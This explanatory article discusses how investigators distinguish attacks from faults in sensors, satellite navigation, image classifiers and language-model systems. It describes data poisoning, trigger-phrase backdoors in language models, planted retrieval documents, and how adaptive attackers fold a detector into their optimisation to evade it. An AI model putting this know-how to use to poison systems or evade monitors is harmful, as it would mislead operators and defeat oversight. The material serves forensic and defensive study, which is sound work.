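In *A Sensor Watermarking Design for Threat Discrimination*, Zhang, Kasis and colleagues (2022) put the watermark on the sensor readings instead. A device at the plant adds it, and a matching device in the control room removes it, so it does not disturb the machine. Both devices switch between patterns on a shared schedule. They stay synchronized if a sensor develops a fault, but not if someone replays recorded readings.

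Only some inputs to a decision-support system allow such checks. A drone's operator could order a small random tilt of the camera and see whether the picture moves. Operators cannot do the same with an intercepted radio message or a satellite photograph that arrived an hour ago, because they cannot change how it was collected.

### Replay or faulty sensor

*Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that tries to determine explicitly whether a replay attack or a physical fault has occurred. The method starts after another detector raises an alarm, and it relies on a difference in how the errors caused by attacks and faults develop.

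During a replay, the controller reacts to the recording, so it sends the plant the same commands it sent when the attacker made the recording. If the plant started from a different state this time, the gap between the recording and reality changes over time according to the plant's physics, whereas a biased sensor's error stays constant.

The method runs two estimators side by side, one that assumes a replay and one that assumes a bias. Each calculates how much of the readings it leaves unexplained, and the most it could leave unexplained if its assumption were true. If the replay estimator exceeds its limit, the method rules out a replay and concludes that the sensor is faulty; if the bias estimator exceeds its limit, the method rules out a bias and concludes that there was a replay. If neither exceeds its limit, the method reaches no verdict.

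This works only if engineers know the plant's equations and an upper limit on the size of each kind of error, and if only one of the two causes is present at a time. The two error patterns must also differ enough that one estimator clearly fails, and Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical condition for how much. They leave outside disturbances, which every real plant has, to future work.

They tested the method in two simulated runs on a plant with two sensors. In one run, an attacker recorded 49.5 seconds of readings and began replaying them at 50 seconds. The bias estimator exceeded its limit, so the method correctly reported an attack. In the other run, constant errors of 12 and 13 units appeared on the two sensors, and the method correctly reported a fault. Two correct results in a simulation without disturbances show that the method can work, but they do not give an error rate.

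The simulated fault was also easy to tell from a replay because it put a bias on both sensors. The plant's equations allow a replay that leaves a constant gap of up to 10 units on the first sensor and no gap on the second. A bias on the first sensor alone would produce exactly the same readings, so the method could not rule out either explanation.

Zhang, Keliris and colleagues write in *Discrimination between Replay Attacks and Sensor Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers cannot simply use their existing fault-finding methods to tell attacks from faults, because those methods do not allow for an opponent who is trying to look normal. The paper's own method can positively identify only sensor faults.

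### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that some attacks are undetectable from the readings, however clever the monitor. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t of a system that starts in state x and suffers an attack u. The attack is undetectable if

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

The right-hand side describes a healthy system that started in a different state and was not attacked. If a healthy system could have produced the same readings, no analysis of those readings can show that there was an attack. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker steals water from a reservoir in a model city network and falsifies measurements to hide the theft.

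They also proved that a watermark does not help against such attacks, although it can expose replays. The proof relies on effects adding up in the linear systems they study. An attacker who only adds to the live readings leaves the response to the watermark in place, so the monitor detects it as usual, whereas a replay overwrites the live readings and destroys the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replays are not the worst attacks.

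These proofs assume an attacker who knows the system's equations and its exact state at every moment, which would be difficult even for a government. The attacker must also control enough of the system. A monitor that models how the machine moves over time is much harder to fool than one that checks each instant separately, and every additional independent sensor may be one more the attacker has to falsify. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about steering. An attacker can push some vehicles further and further off course while the readings look normal, depending on what the sensors measure.

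An attack that is invisible at the time can also be discovered later. When someone finds the reservoir empty, the readings that showed it full are themselves evidence. A broken gauge might stick or drift, but it would rarely produce a full day of plausible readings, with normal noise, that exactly cancelled the loss. So investigators should keep readings that looked healthy at the time, since these may be the best evidence of an attack.

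### Logs and learned classifiers

If engineers cannot tell the cause from the readings alone, they can check the path the readings took. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, do this for networks of small power sources such as solar panels and batteries. They compare the same measurement at the device, in the network message that carried it, and in the log of the program that received it.

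In one test, the device measured about 1,157,000, while the message and the log both showed about 1,430,000. The value had changed in transit, which pointed to false data injected into the network. An unusual value that is the same in the device, the message and the log suggests an equipment fault. If the value arrives intact but goes wrong during the program's calculations, an attacker may have altered the computer's memory.

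The method gave the right answer in four cases: one fault, one injection of false data and two attacks on memory. Ahsan and colleagues built a fifth case to defeat it, in which the equipment had a real fault and an attacker also changed the number slightly in transit. The method identified only the false data and missed the fault. Operators who accepted that answer would search for an intruder and leave the broken equipment in place. The study doesn't include error rates, and an analyst still has to choose which path through the program to examine and draw the conclusion.

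Researchers can measure a machine-learning model's error rate by testing it on thousands of labelled samples. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025) simulated a small power grid with 11 kinds of physical fault and 6 kinds of attack, and trained 12 models to identify which was occurring. Eight models were more than 99% accurate on samples held back from training.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. The training data contained each fault or attack only once, for half a second, and the held-back samples were a random fifth of the same recording, with readings about 0.2 milliseconds apart, so the models mostly had to recognise other instants of events they had already seen. A better test used a separate six-second stream with three faults and two attacks, and let a model decline to answer if its confidence was below 60%.

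| Model | Error on held-back samples | Share of the stream it answered | Error during faults and attacks, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (best of three) | 0.12% | 98.8% | 0.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.15% | 95.7% | 0.4% |
| Support vector machine | 0.14% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Random forest | 0.12% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Extra trees | 0.31% | 10.8% | 0% |

The extra-trees model made no errors because it rarely gave a label. An investigator with weeks to spare might accept that, but an operator who needs an immediate answer could not. The neural network did much better, but its 0.3% error figure includes every kind of wrong label, such as one type of fault mistaken for another, so it doesn't measure how often attacks were mistaken for faults. The figure also comes from only five events.

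More importantly, none of the simulated attackers tried to imitate a fault. Most attacks only rescaled a current or voltage measurement, which leaves a fairly regular pattern for a model to learn. Abukhousa and colleagues also warn that the models usually have to be retrained after any change in the grid's layout or operation. A military network changes constantly and provides few confirmed attacks for training.

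### Satellite navigation

A targeting system can do little with a drone's picture of farm lorries without coordinates, which usually come from GPS or another satellite navigation system. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals arrive very weak, so a transmitter on the ground can easily drown them out or imitate them.

*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains that jamming, unlike spoofing, stops a receiver from working out any position. The two can still look alike at first. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, jamming may make the position on a map freeze or jump about, and a sudden jump is also a common sign of spoofing. The table lists the usual differences and shows how a receiver fault would look.

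| | Jamming | Spoofing | Receiver fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver itself | Noise rises, and the position disappears or becomes erratic | The signal looks healthy, but the position or time is false | Errors continue even in places with no interference |
| Other receivers nearby | They have the same trouble, usually less with distance | They often report false positions too | They work normally |
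| Inertial sensors | They continue to give a smooth track | They disagree with a sudden jump, but may miss a slow drift | They disagree with the receiver |
| Direction of the signals | Strong noise comes from the jammer | All the "satellites" lie in one direction if there is one transmitter | Genuine signals come from all over the sky |

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, so no radio signal can mislead them. The difference between the satellite position and the inertial position is another residual with the same weakness. A small constant error b in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.001 metres per second squared, the inertial position is off by about 2 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten. A spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough can stay within that margin, so the comparison will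 show nothing unusual.

The direction of satellite signals is harder to fake. A receiver with several antennas can measure where each signal comes from, and genuine satellites are spread across the sky. An attacker would need several transmitters in different places to imitate this. Reflections from buildings also make signals arrive from odd directions, but they rarely make every signal appear to come from the same place, as a single transmitter would.

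Many receivers together give stronger evidence than one. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) searches for signs of spoofing in AIS data, the positions that ships broadcast automatically. On 9–11 January 2026, ships near the Danish island of Bornholm and others north-east of Estonia suddenly appeared in the same clusters around Kaliningrad and Klaipeda. Faults in separate ships' receivers would not all produce the same false positions. But AIS data also has gaps when messages don't get through, and in one region the study could not distinguish spoofing from these gaps.

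Haley and Goward (2026) report in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* that seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach told traffic controllers late on the night of 29 January 2026 that they had lost GPS. The tracks of at least seven vessels contained jumps consistent with spoofing. One container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots, and another vessel stopped broadcasting its position for nearly an hour. Aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands had similar trouble, and government reference stations on land recorded abnormal signal strength on two GPS frequencies. All of this happened within one hour, in an area more than 100 miles across.

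Ships, aircraft and fixed stations would not all develop receiver faults in the same hour. A faulty satellite is also unlikely, because it would have affected a much larger area. The remaining explanation is a transmitter, and nothing in the signals would have ruled out a foreign attack on a major American port.

The United States itself probably caused the interference. Six days later, the minutes of the local harbour safety committee recorded that officials had identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward think it was most likely a test at the Point Mugu Sea Range, though they say the data does not make this certain. If they are right, the interference was deliberate but not foreign, so it was neither an attack nor a technical failure. The measurements showed that someone was transmitting, but identifying a likely source required a test schedule.

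NATO would have the same problem on a larger scale, because its own forces jam signals too. An investigator would need access to allied test schedules and jamming plans, some of them secret, before blaming an adversary. A matching entry in a schedule would not rule out an attack, because the US Coast Guard publishes its list of GPS tests every month and an attacker could choose a night when a test was due.

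In a war zone, interference may be easier to recognize than to attribute. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that as the first American and Israeli strikes hit Iran on 28 February 2026, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. With so many ships affected at once, interference was the obvious explanation. But all sides in such conflicts jam and spoof, mainly to protect themselves from drones and missiles, so a crew could be fairly sure that interference was the cause without knowing which side was responsible or whether anyone had meant to affect their ship.

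### Images and other model inputs

No equation predicts what the next drone image should look like, so an image has no exact residual and detectors have to use substitutes. Some measure how far the model's internal activity is from the activity that the training images produced. This catches many unusual inputs, but fog, snow or an unfamiliar type of lorry can also raise the score. A high score is as ambiguous as a chi-square alarm because it does not separate an adversarial input from a distribution shift.

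Other detectors look for signs specific to attacks. One method is to blur or crop the image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. The idea is that an adversarial image is tuned so finely that a small alteration will change the answer back, whereas a mistake caused by unfamiliar terrain should be more stable. Another method is to train a second model on examples of adversarial images. Both can work against an attacker who does not know about them.

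They usually fail against an attacker who does. To fool a model, an attacker searches for the smallest change to an image, δ, that produces the wrong label. If there is a detector, the attacker adds it to the search:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \text{size}(\delta) + c \times \big(\text{model's remaining accuracy} + \text{detector's suspicion}\big)$$

The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to success relative to keeping the change small. The same automatic procedure that finds an image to fool the model then finds one that fools both.

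Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did this to ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and defeated all ten. The most resistant detector ran the model many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It forced the attackers to change the images more but did not stop them. The detectors' designers had found real peculiarities in the adversarial images they studied, but these came from the particular attacks used to make those images, and a different attack did not leave them.

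Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022) explains why detection is so difficult. With a perfect detector for changes up to a certain size, every altered image would either get the right label or set off an alarm. If an attacker altered an image by at most half that size, a defender could search all the images within the same half-size distance of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts. The search would always find one, because the original image is within that distance. Any image it found would also be close enough to the original for its label to be right. A perfect detector would therefore give a classifier that resists attacks of half the size, which researchers had tried for years to build with limited success.

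The search would take far too long to run, but the argument is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 13 published detectors. For 11 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which suggests that the tests had been too weak. The same doubt should apply to any detector, including the power-grid models above, until someone who knows how it works has tried to fool it.

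Investigators of a military error can use evidence beyond the single image a detector analyses. If the model mistook farm lorries for missile launchers because of low winter light, it should make the same mistake with other lorries photographed nearby in that light. If it misidentified only vehicles with a certain painted pattern, and identifies them correctly when an analyst covers the pattern, an adversarial input becomes much more likely. Radar or infrared images of the same vehicles can also show what they were, because paint designed to fool a camera may not affect other sensors.

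Even a pattern on the vehicle does not show whether its owner meant to fool the model. Armies have painted vehicles and covered them with nets for more than a century to hide them from human eyes, and a model may fail on a kind of net that was missing from its training data. In that case the adversary meant to deceive someone, but may not have known that the model existed.

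## Telling planted information from bad or missing data

A decision-support system can misidentify farm lorries as an air-defence unit even when every camera and sensor is working. A database may have wrongly listed the unit at that location, or the system may have been trained on pictures that mislabelled vehicles of that shape as missile launchers. An investigator then has to find out where the false information came from and whether anyone put it there to deceive.

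False information can enter a model during training, which spreads it across the model's internal numbers like everything else the model learns. It can also enter when the model answers a question, through material that a user supplies or the system looks up. Most systems that look things up use retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts the question and every document in a database into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then pastes the few documents closest to the question, often five, into the model's prompt. These documents do not change the model itself, so deleting a bad one removes its effect.

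| Route | Hostile cause | Innocent causes of the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An intruder labels pictures of lorries as missile launchers | Labellers make the same mistake, or the training set contains too few lorries of that type |
| Retrieval or user input | An adversary plants a report of an air-defence unit | The unit left years ago and nobody deleted the record, or the database has nothing on the town and the model makes something up |

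Investigators can often trace an error's route by asking the model the same question with retrieval switched off. If the error disappears, a retrieved document probably caused it. If it remains, the model either learned it in training or generated it without a source. The test doesn't show intent, because each route can have hostile or innocent causes.

### Outdated and damaged records

Ordinary errors in a database can do as much harm as an attack. For *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) had a language model write a short reference article containing the answer to each of about 14,000 exam questions, then write 12 damaged versions of each article. They tested five models on 700 of the questions and controlled which versions the models could retrieve. The smallest model answered 42.3% correctly with no articles, 98.6% with clean ones, and 27% with articles that confidently gave a wrong answer.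 Mistyped figures and irrelevant filler did much less damage because the model could still use what it had learned in training.

Yang and colleagues meant the confidently written but wrong articles to represent outdated or wrongly entered records. A saboteur would write much the same thing, so an investigator can't tell sabotage from bad records by how much worse the model's answers get.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms in which the official answer had changed. After reading a document that gave the old, once-correct answer, a Llama model gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own, and a Qwen model to 37%. The figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, had the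 same problem and abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

Nobody forged anything in these tests. Investigators should expect many such cases in military databases. Outdated data is also the preliminary explanation for the strike on the school at Minab.

Dating each document helped little. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and obsolete the second. The models' answers barely changed. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A military database could therefore store an expiry date with each record. Preferring newer documents reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage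 points where the dates were accurate, but it is riskier because an adversary can put today's date on a planted document.

### Russian claims in chatbots

The best-known dispute about planted documents concerns public chatbots and the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate pro-Russian stories in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard attributed this to "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods, hoping developers will train models on them or chatbots will find them in a search.

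Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested this against a more innocent explanation, the data void, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 32 answers per question and 416 in total. They coded by hand whether each answer supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

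Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those used the site to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which is still a poor way to describe a propaganda outlet. Whether an answer cited a Pravda site depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
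|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's test | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian missile? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all its questions, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as false. Those differences in method could account for much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

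Their conclusion is plausible, but the pattern in the table is weak evidence for it. They expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations on all kinds of topics. But a propagandist can hardly outrank the many reputable articles on whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, so even a network built solely to deceive chatbots would succeed mostly on obscure questions. The pattern is about equally likely under both explanations, giving it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

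The study has a better argument, based on what the network publishes. The network translates pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover the same topic, whereas a network that targeted data voids would concentrate on neglected topics. This is evidence against careful targeting, but weaker evidence against crude grooming, since a network that publishes about everything will fill many voids by accident.

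The sample was also narrow. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none, so the result may depend largely on how one product searches the web. Alyukov and colleagues' *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that each chatbot controlled whether it searched the web. A false answer could therefore have come from training or from a web page, and the two sources would need different remedies.

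Other researchers give deliberate manipulation more weight. Lawfare, an American national security publication, attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that spread widely enough to reach search results, and others to direct attempts to corrupt the models. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, cites earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Riddle, which covers Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce.

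This seems right. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a false article, but not why somebody wrote it. The Pravda stories were deliberate propaganda, but it is unclear whether their publishers were targeting chatbots or only human readers.

To help answer this question, researchers could ask chatbots about obscure topics that do not interest Moscow. If the answers cite equally poor sources, data voids alone are enough to explain the Pravda citations. Researchers could also publish a reliable article on one of the obscure claims and see whether the Pravda citations stop, though this would test only the mechanism, not the motive. Evidence of motive would have to come from the network itself, for example if its operators started writing about topics soon after searches on them came up empty, or designed pages to suit automatic crawlers better than human readers. The operators' instructions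 or contracts would be stronger evidence.

Many military questions resemble the obscure ones in this study. The web has many articles about NATO and Ukraine, but a database might hold only one report on the vehicles outside a small town. An adversary would need to plant only that report, and no other report would contradict an honest mistake in it.

### Tracing an error to the training data

When an error came from training, investigators can try to work backwards from the wrong answer to the records that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) developed the first method for this in *Poison Forensics*. If a model labels any lorry with a yellow square on it as a launcher, the investigator needs a misclassified picture, the label the model gave it, the model and all of its training data.

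Retraining the model without each record in turn would take far too long. It would also reveal little, because poisoned records usually work as a group and removing one hardly changes the result. The method looks for the whole group instead:

1. Estimate how each training record affected the final layer of the model.
2. Sort the records into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Adjust the model so that it approximately forgets one cluster, and measure its confidence in the wrong answer again.
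4. If its confidence has not fallen, treat that cluster as innocent, set it aside and split the rest. Stop when no cluster can be set aside.

The method measures confidence with a quantity called the loss, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer:

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

In one test on a poisoned image classifier, the average loss was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong answer. After the model unlearned an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, or about 98%, because the poisoned records made up a larger share of the remaining training data. After it unlearned the poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, or about 0.1%, a difference large enough to make the poisoned cluster easy to identify.

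Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers in each. At least 98.4% of the records it flagged were really poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Attackers who knew about the method could interfere with it only by accepting a serious drawback. In one test, they added 10,000 records designed to blur the line between the clusters. The share of flagged records that were really poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then succeeded only 21% of the time.

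The first round of the search can also show whether poisoning is a likely cause. An ordinary misclassification, or one caused by an adversarial input, usually depends on much of what the model has learned, so making the model forget either cluster changes its answer, and the method cannot rule out either one. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 500 ordinary errors and 2,000 adversarial inputs, and it attributed none of them to poisoning. For ordinary errors on these datasets, that suggests a false alarm rate below about 0.6%.

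However, those 500 errors were pictures that the models happened to get wrong, not errors caused by honest mistakes in the training data. If a careless contractor had labelled a whole batch of lorries as launchers, making the model forget that batch would probably remove the error, just as it would with poisoned records. The method would then correctly identify the records responsible, but an investigator who took its result as proof of an attack would be wrong.

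Military data may also be unbalanced, with thousands of pictures of lorries and only a few of a rare launcher. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method performs less well on such training data.

### 250 documents

The training sets in those tests contained at most 2.6 million pictures, and the main backdoor attacks poisoned a tenth of the training data. Large language models learn from far more material, and an attacker can succeed by poisoning a far smaller share of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that the trained model would produce gibberish whenever it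 saw the phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably.

In these experiments, a larger training set did not dilute the poison, though many people had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

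This makes it very hard to find the poisoned documents before anything goes wrong. If an average document is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents. An inspector who read a million of them at random would expect to find about one poisoned document. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean ones would produce about 260,000 false alarms, more than 1,000 for each poisoned document it caught.

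The search may be much easier after a failure. If investigators have the input that set off the backdoor, they can search the training data for unusual phrases from it, and a simple text search would find every document that contains the trigger. This works only if they have the right input and the trigger is a fixed phrase. A topic or writing style used as a trigger would be harder to find. The experiments also did not include models as large as today's best. Gibberish output is easy to notice, but a backdoor that mislabels one kind of vehicle might go unnoticed for years.

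Access to the training data is often a bigger obstacle than its size. A ministry that buys a commercial language model normally does not receive this data, so it cannot search it for a phrase or use the clustering method. It would have to rely on the supplier or on scans of the model itself for hidden behaviour.

### Tracing an error to a retrieved document

A military that runs its own database does have the documents its systems retrieve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics, a tool that starts from a question and the wrong answer it received. The tool retrieves the five documents closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one pushes the reader towards that answer. It replaces the documents that do and repeats the check until it has five that do not. Across three kinds of attack and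 three collections of documents, it judged at least 97.4% of texts correctly.

The tool then asks the original question again. If the same wrong answer comes back after it has removed every suspect document, it concludes that no attack caused the error. If the wrong answer disappears, that doesn't prove an attack, because the language model has instructions to ignore whether a text is true and has no information about who wrote it or why. A genuine but outdated report of an air-defence unit pushes the reader towards the wrong answer just as a forged one would, so the tool would probably label it as poisoned too. Someone still has to work out how the document responsible got there.

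Later methods mostly improve the search for planted texts. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, report that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between a planted text and the wrong answer. Their tool, RAGOrigin, scores each text on how close the retrieval software's list of numbers for it is to the list for the question, how well its meaning matches the question, and how much it encourages the wrong answer. It then separates the high-scoring texts from the rest. It consistently found the planted texts in tests with 15 kinds of attack, including on a collection of 16.7 million texts. However, it assumes that users report errors honestly, so a hostile insider could report a correct answer as false, and staff might then delete the genuine documents that supported it.

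Both tools work only after someone has identified the wrong answer, but a commander usually wants a warning before then. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method without this requirement. It searches the retrieved documents for words with an unusual influence on the model's answer, and it detected planted texts more accurately than RAGForensics in less time per question. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a tool that tries to find the exact planted passage within a document, using a log of the question and what the system retrieved. This would help if an intruder had altered one sentence in a long, otherwise genuine report but had not altered the log.

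The text of a document can sometimes show that it was planted. In one common attack, each planted text begins with the question the attacker expects a user to ask, so that the software will rank it highly. Other attacks hide instructions to the model in the text. An old intelligence report would rarely contain either, so either one has a high likelihood ratio for planting. But a careful forger would leave both out and write something that resembles the other reports in the database.

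### Provenance as evidence

The history of a record is better evidence of intent than its wording. This recorded history, called provenance, includes who created the data, what they based it on and who has changed it since. Suppose investigators trace the farm lorries error to a database entry that places an air-defence unit at the edge of the town. An allied survey team may have made the entry eight years ago, when it was true. A contractor may have made it last year, along with 40 similar mistakes in other districts. Or it may have appeared last week under the name of an officer who was on leave. The wording could be the same in all three cases, but only the last history suggests an intruder.

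Even that history is inconclusive, because a colleague may have used the officer's account for convenience. Investigators would want to know whether the account changed other entries and where its user connected from.

Shan and colleagues require good provenance before blaming anyone. Because an attacker could craft an error so that the search points to an innocent data supplier, they also want a person to confirm the result before any lasting decision. They consider protecting provenance records an unsolved problem. An intruder who can change a database entry may be able to change its history too.

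A digital signature is a code that no longer matches an entry if anyone alters the text. If an entry still matches the signature from the day an analyst filed it, later tampering is unlikely unless someone stole the analyst's signing key. But a signature can't show that the entry was true. An analyst fooled by an inflatable launcher would sign a false report in good faith, and the signature would still be valid.

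Open sources are harder to check because web pages rarely have a reliable history. Archived copies can show when a page appeared, and investigators can check whether its supposed author exists. Ten websites that copied the same story count as one piece of evidence.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the intelligence report. They called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed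 AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, gives a fuller summary of CNN's account. The analyst worked at Special Operations Command and entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with open sources and with intercepted signals from secret government databases, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

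The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to relying on reports in that format, and a finished report could easily hide that its main claim came from a chatbot. If the report also went into a database that other systems search, it could mislead those systems too, and its recorded origin would be a genuine American intelligence command.

The public evidence favours an innocent cause. One of CNN's sources spoke of a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model makes up, and described the case as one of several. None of the accounts mentions planted information. Models also hallucinate often, which makes an innocent cause more likely.

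But the evidence is thin. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot confused two similar materials or made up the cargo. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. This may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official quoted by Hindustan Times described the government's tools as mostly copies of commercial ones. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through. The Pentagon has not commented.

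Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the ship to illustrate the danger of mixing secret intelligence with open sources. The danger is real because anyone can publish a web page, and the chatbot may give it the same weight as an intercepted message. It is unknown whether a web page contributed to this error, but an investigator with access to the analyst's session could find out with a few checks.

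| Check | Planted text | Outdated or mistaken text | Error by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the manifest and everything the chatbot retrieved | A text makes the false claim | A text makes the false claim | No text makes it |
| Remove the suspect text and ask again | The error usually disappears | The error usually disappears | There is no such text to remove |
| Give the same material to other models | They often repeat the claim | They often repeat the claim | They usually give different answers |
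| Trace the history of the text | It has a false author or an unexplained change | It has a real source who was wrong or out of date | There is no such text to trace |

The first check is the simplest and would probably have settled the question. If neither the manifest nor any retrieved text linked the cargo to nuclear weapons, the chatbot introduced the link, and the investigator could rule out a planted document. A backdoor in the model could in theory produce the same result, but an attacker would have had to prepare it before anyone asked about this ship. If one of the texts did contain the claim, the second and third checks would confirm that the text influenced the chatbot's answer, but they wouldn't show whether it was forged. The investigator would then have to trace the text's history.

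The third check assumes that different chatbots are unlikely to invent the same falsehood in reply to the same question, an argument Alyukov and colleagues also make. This rule is useful but not certain, because models trained on similar material can share misconceptions. For example, if the cargo was an industrial material that also has a nuclear use, several models might make the same mistake.

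An analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest in minutes, before writing the report. But officials told CNN that the American military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

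## Looking for tampering inside the model

If the sensors, database and retrieved documents behind the farm lorry error are all sound, the investigator has to examine the model. An attacker may have given it a backdoor that makes it label lorries as missile launchers only when a particular trigger is present.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of code and weights. The code is ordinary software that malware scanners can check. The weights are large tables of numbers that the code combines with each input to produce an answer. A reviewer cannot find a planted rule by reading the weights, because the rule exists only as small changes to a great many numbers, most of which also serve other purposes.

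Searching the training data may not reveal tampering, because an attacker can edit the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique called BadEdit, which inserts a backdoor this way using only 15 ordinary examples and tampered copies of them. In many tests on two language models, the backdoors worked nearly every time.

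Examiners cannot detect tampering just by reading the model's weights, so they search for inputs that act as triggers, compare the model's internal activity with that of clean models, or look for unusual statistical patterns in the weights.

### Searching for a planted answer

BAIT, a tool from a team led by Purdue University, searches for the attacker's planted answer instead of the trigger, because there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 33 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens.

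Suppose an attacker has trained a model to respond to a secret phrase with "Michael! He is the best!", one of the planted answers in BAIT's tests. The training ties each token of that sentence so strongly to the next that the model tends to finish the sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Collect a set of ordinary prompts on unrelated subjects.
2. Take one token from the vocabulary, such as "Michael", and add it after every prompt as if the model had begun its answer with it.
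3. Work out how probable each possible next token is, averaged over all the prompts.
4. If some token has a high average, add it to the answer and repeat the calculation. If none does, give up on that beginning.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary. If the best sentence scores above 0.9, report a backdoor.

With n prompts x₁ to xₙ and an answer that so far consists of tokens t₁ to tₖ, the average for a candidate next token t is:

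$$\bar{p}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(t \mid x_i, t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

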